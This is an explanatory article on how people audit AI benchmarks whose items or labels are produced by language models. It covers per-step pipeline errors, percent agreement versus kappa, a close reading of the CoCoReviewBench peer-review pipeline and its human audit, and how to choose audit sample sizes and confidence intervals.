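# Human verification of machine-built benchmarks: sampling, per-step accuracy and annotator bias on disputed labels

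## What is a machine-built benchmark, and what is a human audit of it meant to show?

A benchmark is a set of test questions, with the answers counted as correct, that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines it in nearly the same way, as "a curated selection of questions and answers". Each question is called an item, and the answer stored with it is its reference label, which many papers call the "gold label" or the "ground truth". A system scores a point when its answer matches the reference label, even if the label is wrong.

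People care about the score because of what it represents. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and treated each as a task plus a metric, or scoring rule, that together represent some phenomenon. In the GSM8K benchmark, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. If a stored answer is wrong, a system that reasons correctly loses the point.

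In a machine-built benchmark, software (usually a language model) produces most of the items or the reference labels. Sometimes the model writes the questions itself. In other cases, it only splits up and labels text that people wrote. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) does this with the peer reviews of 3,900 conference papers, 50 of which PhD students then checked. Either way, the work usually involves a series of operations, called pipeline steps, such as extracting a number or deciding which side of a dispute was right. In an audit, people check some or all of the items after the pipeline has produced them.

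### Why builders hand the work to language models

Researchers build benchmarks by machine mostly because experts are expensive and slow. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, took nearly 1,000 experts and a $500,000 prize pool, according to *EternalMath* (2026), which uses software to turn theorems into test problems. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, drew its tasks from workers in 44 occupations. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate that those tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. They estimate that their own queries, taken from public chat logs or written by a language model, cost under $1,000.

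The gap is just as wide for other kinds of test. In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an image-understanding benchmark with 5,900 new items in one to two hours for about $30. They estimate from earlier studies that building a benchmark of that size by hand takes one to two months and costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned a single day's news into 2,350 multiple-choice questions for $4.21, including the cost of a second pass in which a model removed unclear questions.

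Prices like these also let builders replace a benchmark often. The questions in a public test set tend to end up in training data, and later systems may then answer them from memory. Questions made from the previous day's news are still too new to have this problem.

A machine-built benchmark isn't always as good as one built by people. Wan and colleagues say that GDPval has the better data, judging by the part OpenAI has published, because its tasks are closer to what workers actually deliver and test more advanced abilities. Still, using language models to generate benchmark items was common even before the current generation of models. In the review by Bean and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2024, 31.2% of benchmarks included such items.

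### One item, three steps

Suppose a builder wants a benchmark of questions about which of two research methods performed better, with answers taken from published papers. Here is an invented paper that compares method A with method B on three tests.

| Test | Method A | Method B | Better result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on news text | 12 | 15 | lower | A |
| Accuracy on science questions | 71% | 74% | higher | B |
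| Accuracy on legal questions | 60% | 58% | higher | A |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The pipeline has three steps. A language model extracts the numbers from the paper, classifies each metric as "higher is better" or "lower is better", then counts the wins and writes the reference label. Here the label should be "A", which wins two tests to one.

Any of the steps can go wrong. During extraction, the model might read 58% as 68%, which would make B the winner of the legal test and flip the label. During classification, it might mark perplexity as "higher is better", which would make the label wrong even with every number right, because B would then win two tests. The model might also miscount at the end.

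Some errors don't change the label. If A had also won the science test, the perplexity mistake would have changed the tally from 3–0 to 2–1, and the label would still have been "A". Two errors can also cancel out. If the two perplexity figures are swapped and the direction is also wrong, A still wins that test. An annotator will find these errors by inspecting each step but miss them by looking only at the final label. So a claim that a benchmark is "95% accurate" means little unless the reader knows what the annotators checked.

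### What papers mean by "human verification"

Papers use this phrase for several activities. The most thorough is a full check, in which people read every item and repair or delete the bad ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, for a benchmark much like the invented one above. Each item describes two research ideas and asks which performed better on a set of tests. A pipeline built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected conference papers, extracted the ideas and results, paired ideas from the same paper, and labeled each pair by majority vote over the tests.

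They then hired 16 computer science or electronic engineering students from 30 candidates and trained them on 50 warm-up examples. The students compared the test examples with the original papers, rewrote the ones they could fix and removed the rest. The most common fault was a mistake about whether a higher or lower score on a metric is better, and perplexity was the typical case. For some metrics, the better direction depends on the paper. For example, the success rate of attacks on a model should be high in a paper that proposes an attack and low in one that proposes a defence. The students also found results that did not exist in the paper, and comparisons with a method that the original researchers had included only as an artificial upper or lower bound.

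Wen and colleagues also checked the checkers. In each of four rounds they drew 400 examples at random and sent them to new annotators. A student earned $5 per annotation, lost $3 if a later annotator showed it to be wrong, and gained $3 for catching somebody else's mistake. The share of mislabels that the new annotators found fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last, or from 44 examples to 10. The final test set has 1,585 items. (The 6,000 items they used for training got no such check.)

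The procedure is strong, and the falling rate is good evidence that the labels improved. But if the four draws were independent and the pool was about as large as the final set, roughly three in ten examples never reached a second annotator. The 2.5% also includes only the mistakes that a second student noticed.

Other full checks show how much a pipeline's own filters can let through. For *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about satellite and aerial images, automatic filters and a panel of models had already cut more than 6,500 candidates to 2,694. Nine experts with doctoral-level training read all of these and removed another 694, about a quarter. *SkillGenBench* (2026), which tests software that generates skills for AI agents, kept 187 of 678 candidates after manual inspection. These rejection rates aren't label error rates, since the reviewers also rejected items for being unclear,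 irrelevant or too easy.

Bean and colleagues recommend verifying all items, "especially for large or automatically generated datasets", but this can be expensive. At the $5 per annotation that Wen and colleagues paid, checking each of the 2,350 news questions of Li and colleagues once would cost $11,750, for a set that cost $4.21 to make. Most builders therefore have people check only a sample, and use the result to estimate how many of the other items are wrong. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, define the error rate as the number of wrong labels divided by the total number of labels. Inspectors estimate this rate from the sample.

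Papers more often report the complement of that figure, measured accuracy, which is the share of audited labels that the annotators accept. Six professional annotators gave each sampled programming problem in *AutoCodeBench* (2025) a yes or a no, and measured accuracy was 87.6%. Liu and colleagues drew 10% of the images for each task, repeated the draw three times, and got an average of 96.06%. Wan and colleagues judged 50 matches between a user's query and a work task, and report that 91% of their pipeline's matches were right.

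A figure estimated from a sample needs a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. Klie and colleagues found that most papers that report an error rate don't include one.

Checking a sample also does little to fix a benchmark. If 87.6% of the items in *AutoCodeBench* are valid, about one in eight is not, and nobody knows which of the uninspected items are invalid.

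The result of an audit depends as much on what the annotators are asked as on the sample. Li and colleagues had two panels of four PhD students check the same pipeline. One panel judged whether questions were clear and unambiguous, and passed 92% of 200. The other compared stored answers with the source articles, 25 per student, and found every one correct. One question that failed the human evaluation asked when the boxer George Foreman was born. It has a correct answer, but it doesn't test knowledge of recent news, since any older model could have learned the date years ago.

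### Agreement, and why percentages flatter it

Some papers that report human verification measure a third thing, agreement, which is how often two labelers give the same answer. The labelers may be two people, or a person and the machine. For the benchmark in *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (2026), four volunteers answered questions about four sampled records of an agent's activity, and their answers matched the machine's in 98.25% of cases. The volunteers gave their own answers, whereas an annotator in a typical accuracy check says yes or no to an existing answer.

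A benchmark's labels can match the majority vote of human annotators on almost every item even when the annotators often disagree with one another. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether language models understand grammatical constructions such as "let alone". Three native English speakers judged which continuation was correct for each of its 896 generated items. At least two of the three chose the intended one in 96.65% of items, but all three gave the same answer in only 83.59%. On the "let alone" items the figures were 97.32% and 66.07%, so the majority vote hides disagreement on about a third of them.

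Plain percentages have another weakness, which is that labelers often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two labelers, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

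Suppose a machine and a person each label the same 100 review comments, and each calls 90 "valid" and 10 "mistaken". They agree on 84 comments, 82 that both call valid and 2 that both call mistaken. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the comments, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, which is very low. If each had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68. The machine and the person agree on 84% of comments mainly because both call nearly all of them valid. They rarely agree on which comments are mistaken, and those are the ones a builder most wants to find. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) accordingly discourages using percent agreement, especially as the only measure.

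### The yardstick is also a person

All of these procedures compare a machine's output with a person's judgment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, similarly advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to validate automated scoring "against human judgements on a representative sample". This is sensible advice, but accuracy measured this way equals true accuracy only if the annotators are right.

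Suppose an audit covers 100 machine-made labels, 90 of them correct. If the annotators wrongly reject 6 correct labels and wrongly accept 5 of the 10 incorrect ones, they accept 89 in total. Measured accuracy is then 89%, close to the true 90%, because their 11 errors nearly cancel out. If they instead distrust one type of label and reject 30 correct ones, while still accepting 5 incorrect ones, measured accuracy falls to 65% even though the labels are the same. The builder can't tell from that figure alone whether the labels or the annotators were at fault.

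The opposite case is harder to notice. An annotator who also believes that high perplexity is good will approve the pipeline's mistake, and the audit will record the wrong label as correct. Adding annotators doesn't help if they share the belief. As Klie and colleagues write, "agreement does not automatically mean correctness". Errors have turned up in well-known benchmarks that people had already checked.

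How much this matters depends on the kind of label. A student annotator who is unsure whether low perplexity is good can look it up. Contested labels are harder to check. When a reviewer calls an experiment unfair and the author replies that the reviewer misread it, the annotator may have to judge a technical argument outside their own specialty, using a few paragraphs written by two people with a stake in the dispute. If the annotator and the machine then disagree, there may be no reference that settles which is right.

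## How was one benchmark built from peer reviews, and how was it checked?

CoCoReviewBench tests AI reviewers, systems that read a research paper and write a review of it. Deng and colleagues presented the benchmark at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They considered human reviews of the same papers, the obvious reference, too incomplete and too often wrong to use without filtering. These reviews are easy to get because ICLR and NeurIPS, two large machine-learning conferences, make many of theirs public on the site OpenReview.

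At such conferences, several reviewers each score a paper and list its strengths and weaknesses. The authors answer in a rebuttal, and the two sides discuss it. A senior reviewer, the area chair, then writes a meta-review that recommends acceptance or rejection. For its track on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled five days for rebuttals and a week each for discussion with the authors, discussion without them, and meta-reviews. ICML requires reviewers to read and acknowledge the authors' response, and limits each of three rounds of discussion to 5,000 characters. A dispute can therefore end after a few paragraphs from each side, without the area chair mentioning it in the meta-review.

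### Why the builders distrust raw reviews

Human reviewers leave a lot out. The builders sorted reviewers' comments into 23 subcategories, such as experimental design, notation and plagiarism. A single reviewer covers 5.10 of these on average, and all the reviewers of a paper together cover 9.23. A simple comparison with the human reviews will therefore penalize an AI reviewer for making a valid point about a subject that no human mentioned.

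To measure this effect, the builders took reviews written by four models and split the comments by whether the human reviewers had covered the same subcategory. A language model then scored both groups against the human reviews on a scale of 1 to 5. The comments on uncovered subcategories scored 0.23 points lower on average. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since these comments also scored 0.15 lower on clarity, which has little to do with the human reviews. But the drop was larger for correctness (0.27) and thoroughness (0.35), the two scores that depend most on agreement with the human reviews. The builders therefore score AI reviewers one subcategory at a time and skip any that the human reviewers didn't cover.

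Reviewers also make mistakes. The builders examined 50 disputes between reviewers and authors and found three causes: reviewers had misunderstood the contribution, missed a detail in the paper, or relied on a false belief about earlier work. Reviewers also contradict each other. In more than 13% of the submissions, the highest and lowest overall scores were at least four points apart.

Deng and colleagues argue that rebuttals, meta-reviews and disagreements between reviewers already contain expert judgments about whether a criticism is right. They chose to use these judgments instead of asking a strong language model which criticisms are wrong, because models often lack the expertise. The pipeline still relies on language models to find and interpret the judgments, using eight kinds of model call.

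### From a review to a reference label

An invented example shows what each call does. Reviewer 1 writes that a paper is clear, that it lacks a proper comparison with the standard method, and that the authors tuned only their own method's settings. Reviewer 2 praises the comparison with the standard method. The authors reply that they tuned both methods the same way, as Section 4 explains. The area chair rejects the paper because the improvement is small.

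The first call segments the text. Simple rules cut it at line breaks and at words such as "However". GPT-5 then gives the same number to all pieces about one point, including any reply from the authors. Reviewer 1's text becomes three opinions, and the authors' reply goes with the third.

In the second call, GPT-5-Mini classifies each opinion into one or more of the 23 subcategories. The praise for the writing and the complaint about tuning are easy to place. The complaint about the comparison is harder to place because the builders' instructions conflict. One rule assigns missing baselines (the existing methods researchers compare a new one against) to experimental design, and another assigns them to comparisons with prior work. An annotator who follows one rule may reject a label that follows the other.

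The third call segments an opinion again if it received several categories, because it may be several opinions. Rules cut the text into smaller parts, GPT-5-Mini classifies each part, and the pipeline splits the opinion wherever the category changes.

In the fourth call, DeepSeek-R1 must group opinions that concern exactly the same thing, even when they contradict each other, so Reviewer 1's complaint about the comparison should go in the same group as Reviewer 2's praise for it. But the model only groups opinions within a subcategory. If the classifier has put the complaint under experimental design and the praise under comparisons, the pipeline will miss the disagreement.

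The fifth and sixth calls deal with disputes between reviewers. DeepSeek-R1 first decides whether the opinions in a group really conflict. A general remark and a specific example don't count as a conflict, and neither do remarks about different qualities, such as speed and accuracy. If the opinions do conflict, the model uses the meta-review as context to decide which are correct.

The last two calls do the same for disputes between a reviewer and the authors. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash each decide whether the authors explicitly reject the reviewer's point, and the pipeline records a dispute only if both models find one. If the authors add a requested experiment while defending their method, the builders count that as compliance, not a dispute. DeepSeek-R1 then decides whether the reviewer was wrong.

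### The meta-review as judge

The builders describe the meta-review as the signal that settles a dispute. But when reviewers disagree with each other, the builders ask the model to assess each opinion's "logical consistency, technical soundness, and alignment with academic standards". This leaves the model a good deal of freedom and requires some of the technical judgment that they didn't trust a language model to make.

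When a reviewer and the authors disagree, DeepSeek-R1 receives the reviewer's opinion, the authors' reply and the meta-review, but not the paper. The benchmark's builders had the papers and checked by date that each version was older than its reviews. By contrast, the AI meta-reviewer described in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) receives the paper's source files and has to check each criticism against them.

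The builders' rules for this last call can also conflict. The model should find the reviewer wrong if the criticism rests on a factual error or a misunderstanding, or if the meta-review supports the authors, even implicitly, and not wrong if the meta-review supports the reviewer or is neutral. In the invented case, the area chair wrote nothing about tuning, so the reviewer is not wrong under the second rule. But if Section 4 does describe equal tuning, the reviewer made a factual error and the first rule applies. The model can't open Section 4, so it has to decide whether to accept the authors' claim without checking it.

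Cases like this are probably common, because an area chair writes a meta-review to justify a decision about the whole paper and does not need to settle every argument. The builders had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the meta-reviews covered the main disputes. Coverage averaged 2.58 for papers with one to four opinions that the pipeline had labelled as wrong, and 2.85 for papers with five or more. It was the lowest of four ratings in both groups, below clarity, grounding in the discussion, and whether a reader could check the judgment. Deng and colleagues accept that meta-reviews are only a rough guide, but argue that they are still more reliable than a model's unaided opinion or the raw reviews.

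### What a verdict changes

The benchmark covers ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2024, with 300 papers from each of the 13 conference years. Each paper has at least three reviewers, and its authors answered at least three quarters of the reviews. The builders balanced the papers across four score bands, so very low and very high scores are more common than in a random sample of submissions. The 3,900 papers have about 14,100 reviews, which the pipeline split into 134,800 opinions. Building the benchmark cost about $1,000, or 26 cents per paper.

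The pipeline sorted these opinions into 115,900 groups, many containing a single opinion. From each group, it kept the longest opinion it hadn't marked wrong, and it dropped groups in which it had marked every opinion wrong. That left 108,600 reference opinions, so it seems to have dropped about 7,300 groups, or 6%, for this reason.

GPT-5-Mini scores an AI reviewer by comparing the reviewer's comments with the reference opinions in the same subcategory. If the pipeline rejects Reviewer 1's complaint about tuning, the complaint is dropped from the references, and an AI reviewer that makes the same complaint may score lower, which is unfair if the complaint was valid. If the pipeline keeps a mistaken complaint, an AI reviewer gets credit for repeating the mistake.

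The filter also removes an opinion only when somebody objects to it. Authors often have reasons to be polite to the people scoring their paper. If they run an unnecessary experiment without complaint or don't answer a mistaken criticism, the reviewer's opinion stays in the benchmark unless another reviewer contradicts it. The 108,600 remaining opinions, which the builders call "correct", include every opinion that nobody contested.

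### Two checks on the pipeline

Before building the benchmark, Deng and colleagues ran six language models on 180 other papers and measured how well each agreed with the rest. They chose a model for each call based mainly on these results and partly on cost. For the human audit, they drew the 50 papers at random from the finished benchmark and hired PhD students in machine learning. The table shows both sets of results.

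| Call | Model chosen | Agreement between models (out of 100) | Accuracy in the human audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Segmentation | GPT-5 | 75.07 | no separate figure |
| 2. Classification | GPT-5-Mini | 75.41 | 85.45% |
| 3. Second segmentation | GPT-5-Mini | 81.36 | no separate figure |
| 4. Grouping | DeepSeek-R1 | 71.58 | 93.41% |
| 5. Finding disputes between reviewers | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.33 | 81.40% (calls 5 and 6 together) |
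| 6. Deciding them | DeepSeek-R1 | 94.00 | see call 5 |
| 7. Finding disputes with authors | GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87.67 | 66.83% (calls 7 and 8 together) |
| 8. Deciding them | DeepSeek-R1 | 89.15 | see call 7 |

The builders used different measures of agreement for different calls, so a score of 94 for one call and 72 for another doesn't mean the first is more reliable. The scores for the last four calls are also somewhat inflated, because the builders treated an answer as correct if at least four of the six models gave it, and the model they were scoring was one of the six.

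Models, like human annotators, can agree on a wrong answer. On the final call, GPT-5 scored 67.68, while the other five models scored between 83 and 89. Either GPT-5 was worse at this task or the other models made the same errors, and we can't tell which without a trusted answer.

The audit figures are accuracies weighted by word count, so longer items count for more. The 85.45% for classification reflects a strict standard, because annotators had to find every category correct. All four figures describe the finished benchmark, so they can also reflect mistakes from an earlier call.

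The builders consider the first three figures high enough to show that the benchmark is reliable. The fourth is much worse. The annotators rejected about a third of the pipeline's results, weighted by length, on disputes between reviewers and authors, and a larger share for rejected papers. The builders mostly blame the annotators, who they think sided too readily with reviewers.

These disputes matter a lot to the builders' case against raw reviews. The builders report that the pipeline found a reviewer wrong in a dispute with the authors in 75.72% of papers, and in a dispute with another reviewer in 22.13%. The larger figure comes from the least accurate part of the pipeline, and the true share is probably lower if the annotators were right to side with reviewers.

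The builders also offer some indirect evidence that the verdicts are sound. They compared individual human reviews with the opinions that the pipeline had kept from other reviewers, and with those it had judged wrong. Agreement averaged 3.55 out of 5 with the kept opinions and 3.08 with the rejected ones. One would expect this difference if the rejected opinions were mistakes, but part of it arises because the pipeline rejects some opinions after another reviewer has contradicted them.

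### What the audit report omits

Deng and colleagues describe the audit in one paragraph, with some further analysis in the appendices. They give no confidence intervals and don't report how many disputes the 50 papers contained. At the benchmark's average, 50 papers would have about 1,700 opinions, but only some would be in dispute, and the 66.83% is based only on those.

They also don't report how many students took part, whether two students ever judged the same item, or how often the students agreed. This makes the lowest figure, 66.83%, hard to interpret. It is a poor result for the pipeline if two students working separately would agree on 95% of the disputes. If they would agree on only 70%, the pipeline does almost as well as a second student would, and the problem is mostly that the disputes are hard to settle.

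The builders also don't say whether the students saw the pipeline's verdict before giving their own. Their statement that annotators classified conflicts in the dataset as incorrect suggests that the students were grading existing labels. If so, anchoring (the pull of an answer already seen) could have raised all four figures. The builders don't explain whether the students looked for disputes that the pipeline had missed. If the students checked only the disputes the pipeline found, the audit can't show how many mistaken criticisms went unnoticed.

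Finally, Deng and colleagues don't state whether the students read the papers, which would be necessary to settle some disputes. When authors reply that a detail is in Section 4, for example, a student without the paper can't check and has to guess who is right, as the pipeline did.

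## How many items must experts check?

Deng and colleagues had students check 50 papers, and audits often use round numbers like this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, a survey of 591 papers that introduced text datasets, found 64 error rates based on a sample, with a median sample of 200 items. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Most used a round number such as 100 or 200, or a percentage of the dataset such as 5%.

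The number of items experts must check depends on what the builder wants to know and how precisely. It is easiest to calculate if the annotators are always right, the builder draws items at random, and errors in different items are independent. Errors in peer reviews are not independent because they tend to cluster within a paper, so an audit of peer reviews usually needs more items than the figures below indicate.

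### Drawing items from a batch

Suppose a benchmark has N labels, D of them wrong, and an expert checks n of them without checking any label twice. The number of errors in the sample, X, then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = k) = C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top of the fraction counts the samples with exactly k wrong labels, and the bottom counts all possible samples. If 2 labels in a batch of 20 are wrong and the expert checks 14, the chance of missing both is C(18, 14) / C(20, 14) = 3,060 / 38,760, or about 8%.

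*Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability* (Darby, 2010) does this calculation for Sandia National Laboratories, which needed to know how many nuclear weapons to test. For a batch of 20 weapons, 14 tests without a failure give 90% confidence that at least 90% of the weapons work. A batch of 532 requires 22 tests, as does any larger batch.

This is why a rule such as "check 1% of the items" makes little sense. It means 10 checks for a benchmark of 1,000 items, which is far too few, and 1,000 for a benchmark of 100,000, which is probably more than the builder needs. When the sample is less than about a tenth of the batch, the batch size hardly matters, and the simpler binomial distribution gives nearly the same answer. The calculations below use the binomial unless they include a batch size.

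### Why the textbook interval fails

Most statistics courses teach this 95% interval, based on the normal distribution:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the share of checked labels that were wrong. If an expert finds 1 error in 50 labels, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, even though an error rate can't be negative. If the expert finds no errors, the interval has zero width, which would mean the whole benchmark is certain to be free of errors, and 50 checks can't establish that.

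The formula often fails when errors are rare. If the true error rate is 2%, a random sample of 50 items has no errors 36% of the time. The interval is then 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so this "95%" interval covers the true rate only about 64% of the time. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 items, the textbook 95% interval covered the true value 92.5% of the time. They studied language model scores, but the same arithmetic applies to audits. Coverage tends to be lower than this average in audits, because builders hope for error rates close to zero.

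The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids the problem by including only the error rates that are compatible with the sample. In the earlier example of 1 error in 50, the upper limit is 10.6%, the error rate at which a sample would contain one error or none only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.05%, the rate at which a sample would contain one error or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval is therefore 0.05% to 10.6%.

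Statisticians disagree about whether the exact interval is the best choice. It covers the true value at least 95% of the time, and usually more, so it is wider than necessary. Klie and colleagues recommend it because they would rather check a few items too many than too few. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or one that Wilson proposed in 1927, both of which have coverage closer to 95% on average. For 5 errors in 50, Wilson's interval is 4.3% to 21.4% and the exact one is 3.3% to 21.8%, so choosing between them matters much less than avoiding the textbook formula.

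Reporting an interval takes almost no work. *LLM_annotate* (2026), a Python package that uses language models to label the actions and traits of fictional characters, has a person check 100 labels by default. It then displays the result with a Bayesian interval. In one case, 95% of the labels were correct, with an interval of 89% to 98%.

The next table gives the margin of error, in percentage points, for four sample sizes. Each margin is the distance from the observed error rate to the farther end of the exact 95% interval.

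| Items checked | If 2% are wrong | If 10% are wrong | If 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.6 | 11.8 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 10.2 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many checks. The margin is widest when about half the labels are wrong, so contested labels need larger samples than easy ones. Deng and colleagues' lowest figure, 66.83% accuracy on disputes between reviewers and authors, would have a margin of about 10 points if it came from 100 independent disputes, or about 5 points if it came from 400.

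### Choosing a sample size in advance

A builder can turn the textbook formula around to plan an audit. For a margin h and an expected error rate p, the sample needs about

n = (1.96 / h)² × p(1 − p)

items. With an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, n is 456. The survey of 591 papers uses this figure to recommend at least 500 checks, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

The builder has to guess the error rate before measuring it, which is the method's weak point. If the true rate is 10% instead of 5%, the margin from 456 checks grows to about 2.8 points. The safe guess is 50%, which gives the largest sample for any chosen margin, and many online calculators use it. Matalonga, Amalfitano and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, used one of these calculators to plan a test of a language model that screened 8,482 documents for a literature review. For a margin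 of 5 points, they needed to check 368 documents.

The model returned no verdict on 95 of the 368 documents, most likely because the files were unavailable. That left 273, which increases the margin of error to about 6 points. Even a margin of 5 points would be of little use to a builder who expects an error rate of 5%, because a measured rate of 5% could mean almost no errors or twice as many.

A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from random selection. The survey describes TACRED, a dataset of relations between people and organizations mentioned in text. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later inspected every item and put the figure at 23.9%. The survey presents this gap as a sample-size problem, but the exact confidence interval for 20 errors in 300 is 4.1% to 10.1%, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. More likely, the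 two teams judged the labels differently. If so, checking 3,000 items the first team's way would have given a similar figure with a narrower interval.

### When the experts find no errors

The calculation is simple for a sample without errors. If a share p of the labels is wrong, n random checks will all come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate above p with 95% confidence, the builder needs enough checks to bring this probability down to 5%:

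n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5%, this gives 58.4, so the builder needs 59 clean items. For 1%, it gives 298.1, so the builder needs 299. Manufacturers use the same rule. The trade magazine Quality Digest gives 59, and Process Excellence Network, a quality-control site, gives 299. As a shortcut, n clean items rule out error rates above roughly 3/n.

These figures are for a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk on underestimating the error rate. A standard two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit falls below 5% only after 72 clean items. Li and colleagues' students checked 100 stored answers and found them all correct. If the students drew the answers at random, the two-sided upper limit is 3.6%, or about 85 wrong answers in a set of 2,350.

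A much smaller clean sample supports a strong claim in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026). The researchers tested a system that extracts details such as doses and visit schedules from clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. To produce the reference answers, they gave GPT-5 the protocol and three candidate answers, one from a person and two from other language models. GPT-5 chose one or wrote its own, and scored its confidence.

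Two experts then split the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35 of them. Both experts also reviewed 24 answers drawn at random from the rest and confirmed them all. Babaeipour and colleagues concluded that their method was about as accurate as "fully manual double-blind annotation".

The 24 clean answers don't show this. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 14.2%. If 5% of the answers were wrong, a random sample of 24 would still contain no errors 29% of the time, and if 10% were wrong, 8% of the time. The experts also excluded the low-confidence group from this sample, and they had just rejected one in eight answers in that group.

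The study's main result is that the best version of the system scored 87.8% against these reference answers. If the error rate in the reference answers is near the upper limit, those errors could account for a good part of the missing 12.2 points.

### Measuring an error rate and finding a rare fault

An audit can also look for a particular fault, such as a formula that the pipeline garbles every time. This needs a different calculation, but Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) conflate the two calculations in *MAPS*. They used Google Translate and a language model to translate 805 tasks for AI agents into 11 languages. Native speakers checked about 2,000 of the translations (the paper also gives the number as 2,200) and found that 94.4% kept enough of the meaning for the task to be answerable.

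Hofman and colleagues give a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, which is 0.98 / √2,000. This assumes the worst case, in which half the translations are unusable. At the rate of unusable translations they observed, the margin is about 1 point. They say any systematic error affecting more than about 2% of the translations "would almost certainly have been detected".

That is true, but it doesn't follow from the margin, which is how far the estimate of 94.4% might be from the true figure. Annotators can see a fault only if the sample includes an example of it. If the fault affects 2% of the translations, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 40 examples, and the chance of missing them all is practically zero. Even if it affects only 0.15%, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. So the audit could catch a fault less than a tenth as common as they suggest, if an annotator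 can recognize it from one example.

The audit is weaker for any single language. The annotators checked about 200 translations in each, which gives a worst-case margin of error of 6.9 points. If the pipeline garbled 8 of the 805 Korean translations, a random sample of 200 would miss all 8 about 10% of the time. The annotators judged 98.9% of the Brazilian Portuguese translations answerable but only 88.1% of the Japanese ones, so the overall figure is of little use to someone who wants to test agents in Japanese.

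### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Sometimes a builder only needs to decide whether a batch is good enough to release. The simplest rule is to check 59 items and accept the batch if all are correct. A batch with 5% errors passes only about 5% of the time. However, a batch with 2% errors passes only about 30% of the time, and one with 1% errors about 55%, so the rule rejects many batches that most builders would be happy to use.

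Drawing another 59 items after a batch fails defeats the purpose of the test, because a batch with 5% errors has a 22% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Builders may still be tempted to do this when a good batch fails.

Acceptance sampling solves the first problem by allowing some errors in the sample. The US military first used it to check equipment on delivery, and Klie and colleagues adapted it to labels. The builder chooses an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then sets two risks. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch with an acceptable error rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch with an unacceptable one.

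Suppose the batch has 1,000 labels, the acceptable rate is 2%, the unacceptable rate is 5%, the producer's risk is 5% and the consumer's risk is 10%. A computer can search for the smallest plan that meets these targets. It starts by allowing no errors. The sample can then have at most 2 items without failing too many good batches, but it needs at least 44 to reject enough bad ones. No sample size meets both conditions, so the computer tries allowing one error, then two, and so on until a sample size meets both.

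The search ends at 8 errors, with a sample of 245. The expert checks 245 labels and accepts the batch if no more than 8 are wrong. A batch with 2% errors passes 96.5% of the time, and one with 5% errors passes 9.9% of the time. (Klie and colleagues print the sample size as 425, apparently with two digits swapped, since a plan with 425 checks would reject about half of the batches with 2% errors.)

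The expert can often stop sooner by checking in stages. In one double plan for the same error rates, the expert checks 144 labels, accepts the batch if 3 or fewer are wrong, and rejects it if more than 9 are. Otherwise the expert checks another 144 and rejects the batch if the total number of errors is above 9. In a sequential plan, the expert decides after every label whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue, based on the number of errors so far.

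Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling needs up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. The saving is largest when the batch is clearly good or bad. They tried the plans on CoNLL-2003, a dataset for finding names in text, in which 6.42% of sentences contain an error. With an acceptable error rate of 1% and an unacceptable rate of 3%, the sequential plan needed 92 checks on average. A single-sample plan needed 585, and a confidence interval with a margin of 1 percentage point needed at least 803.

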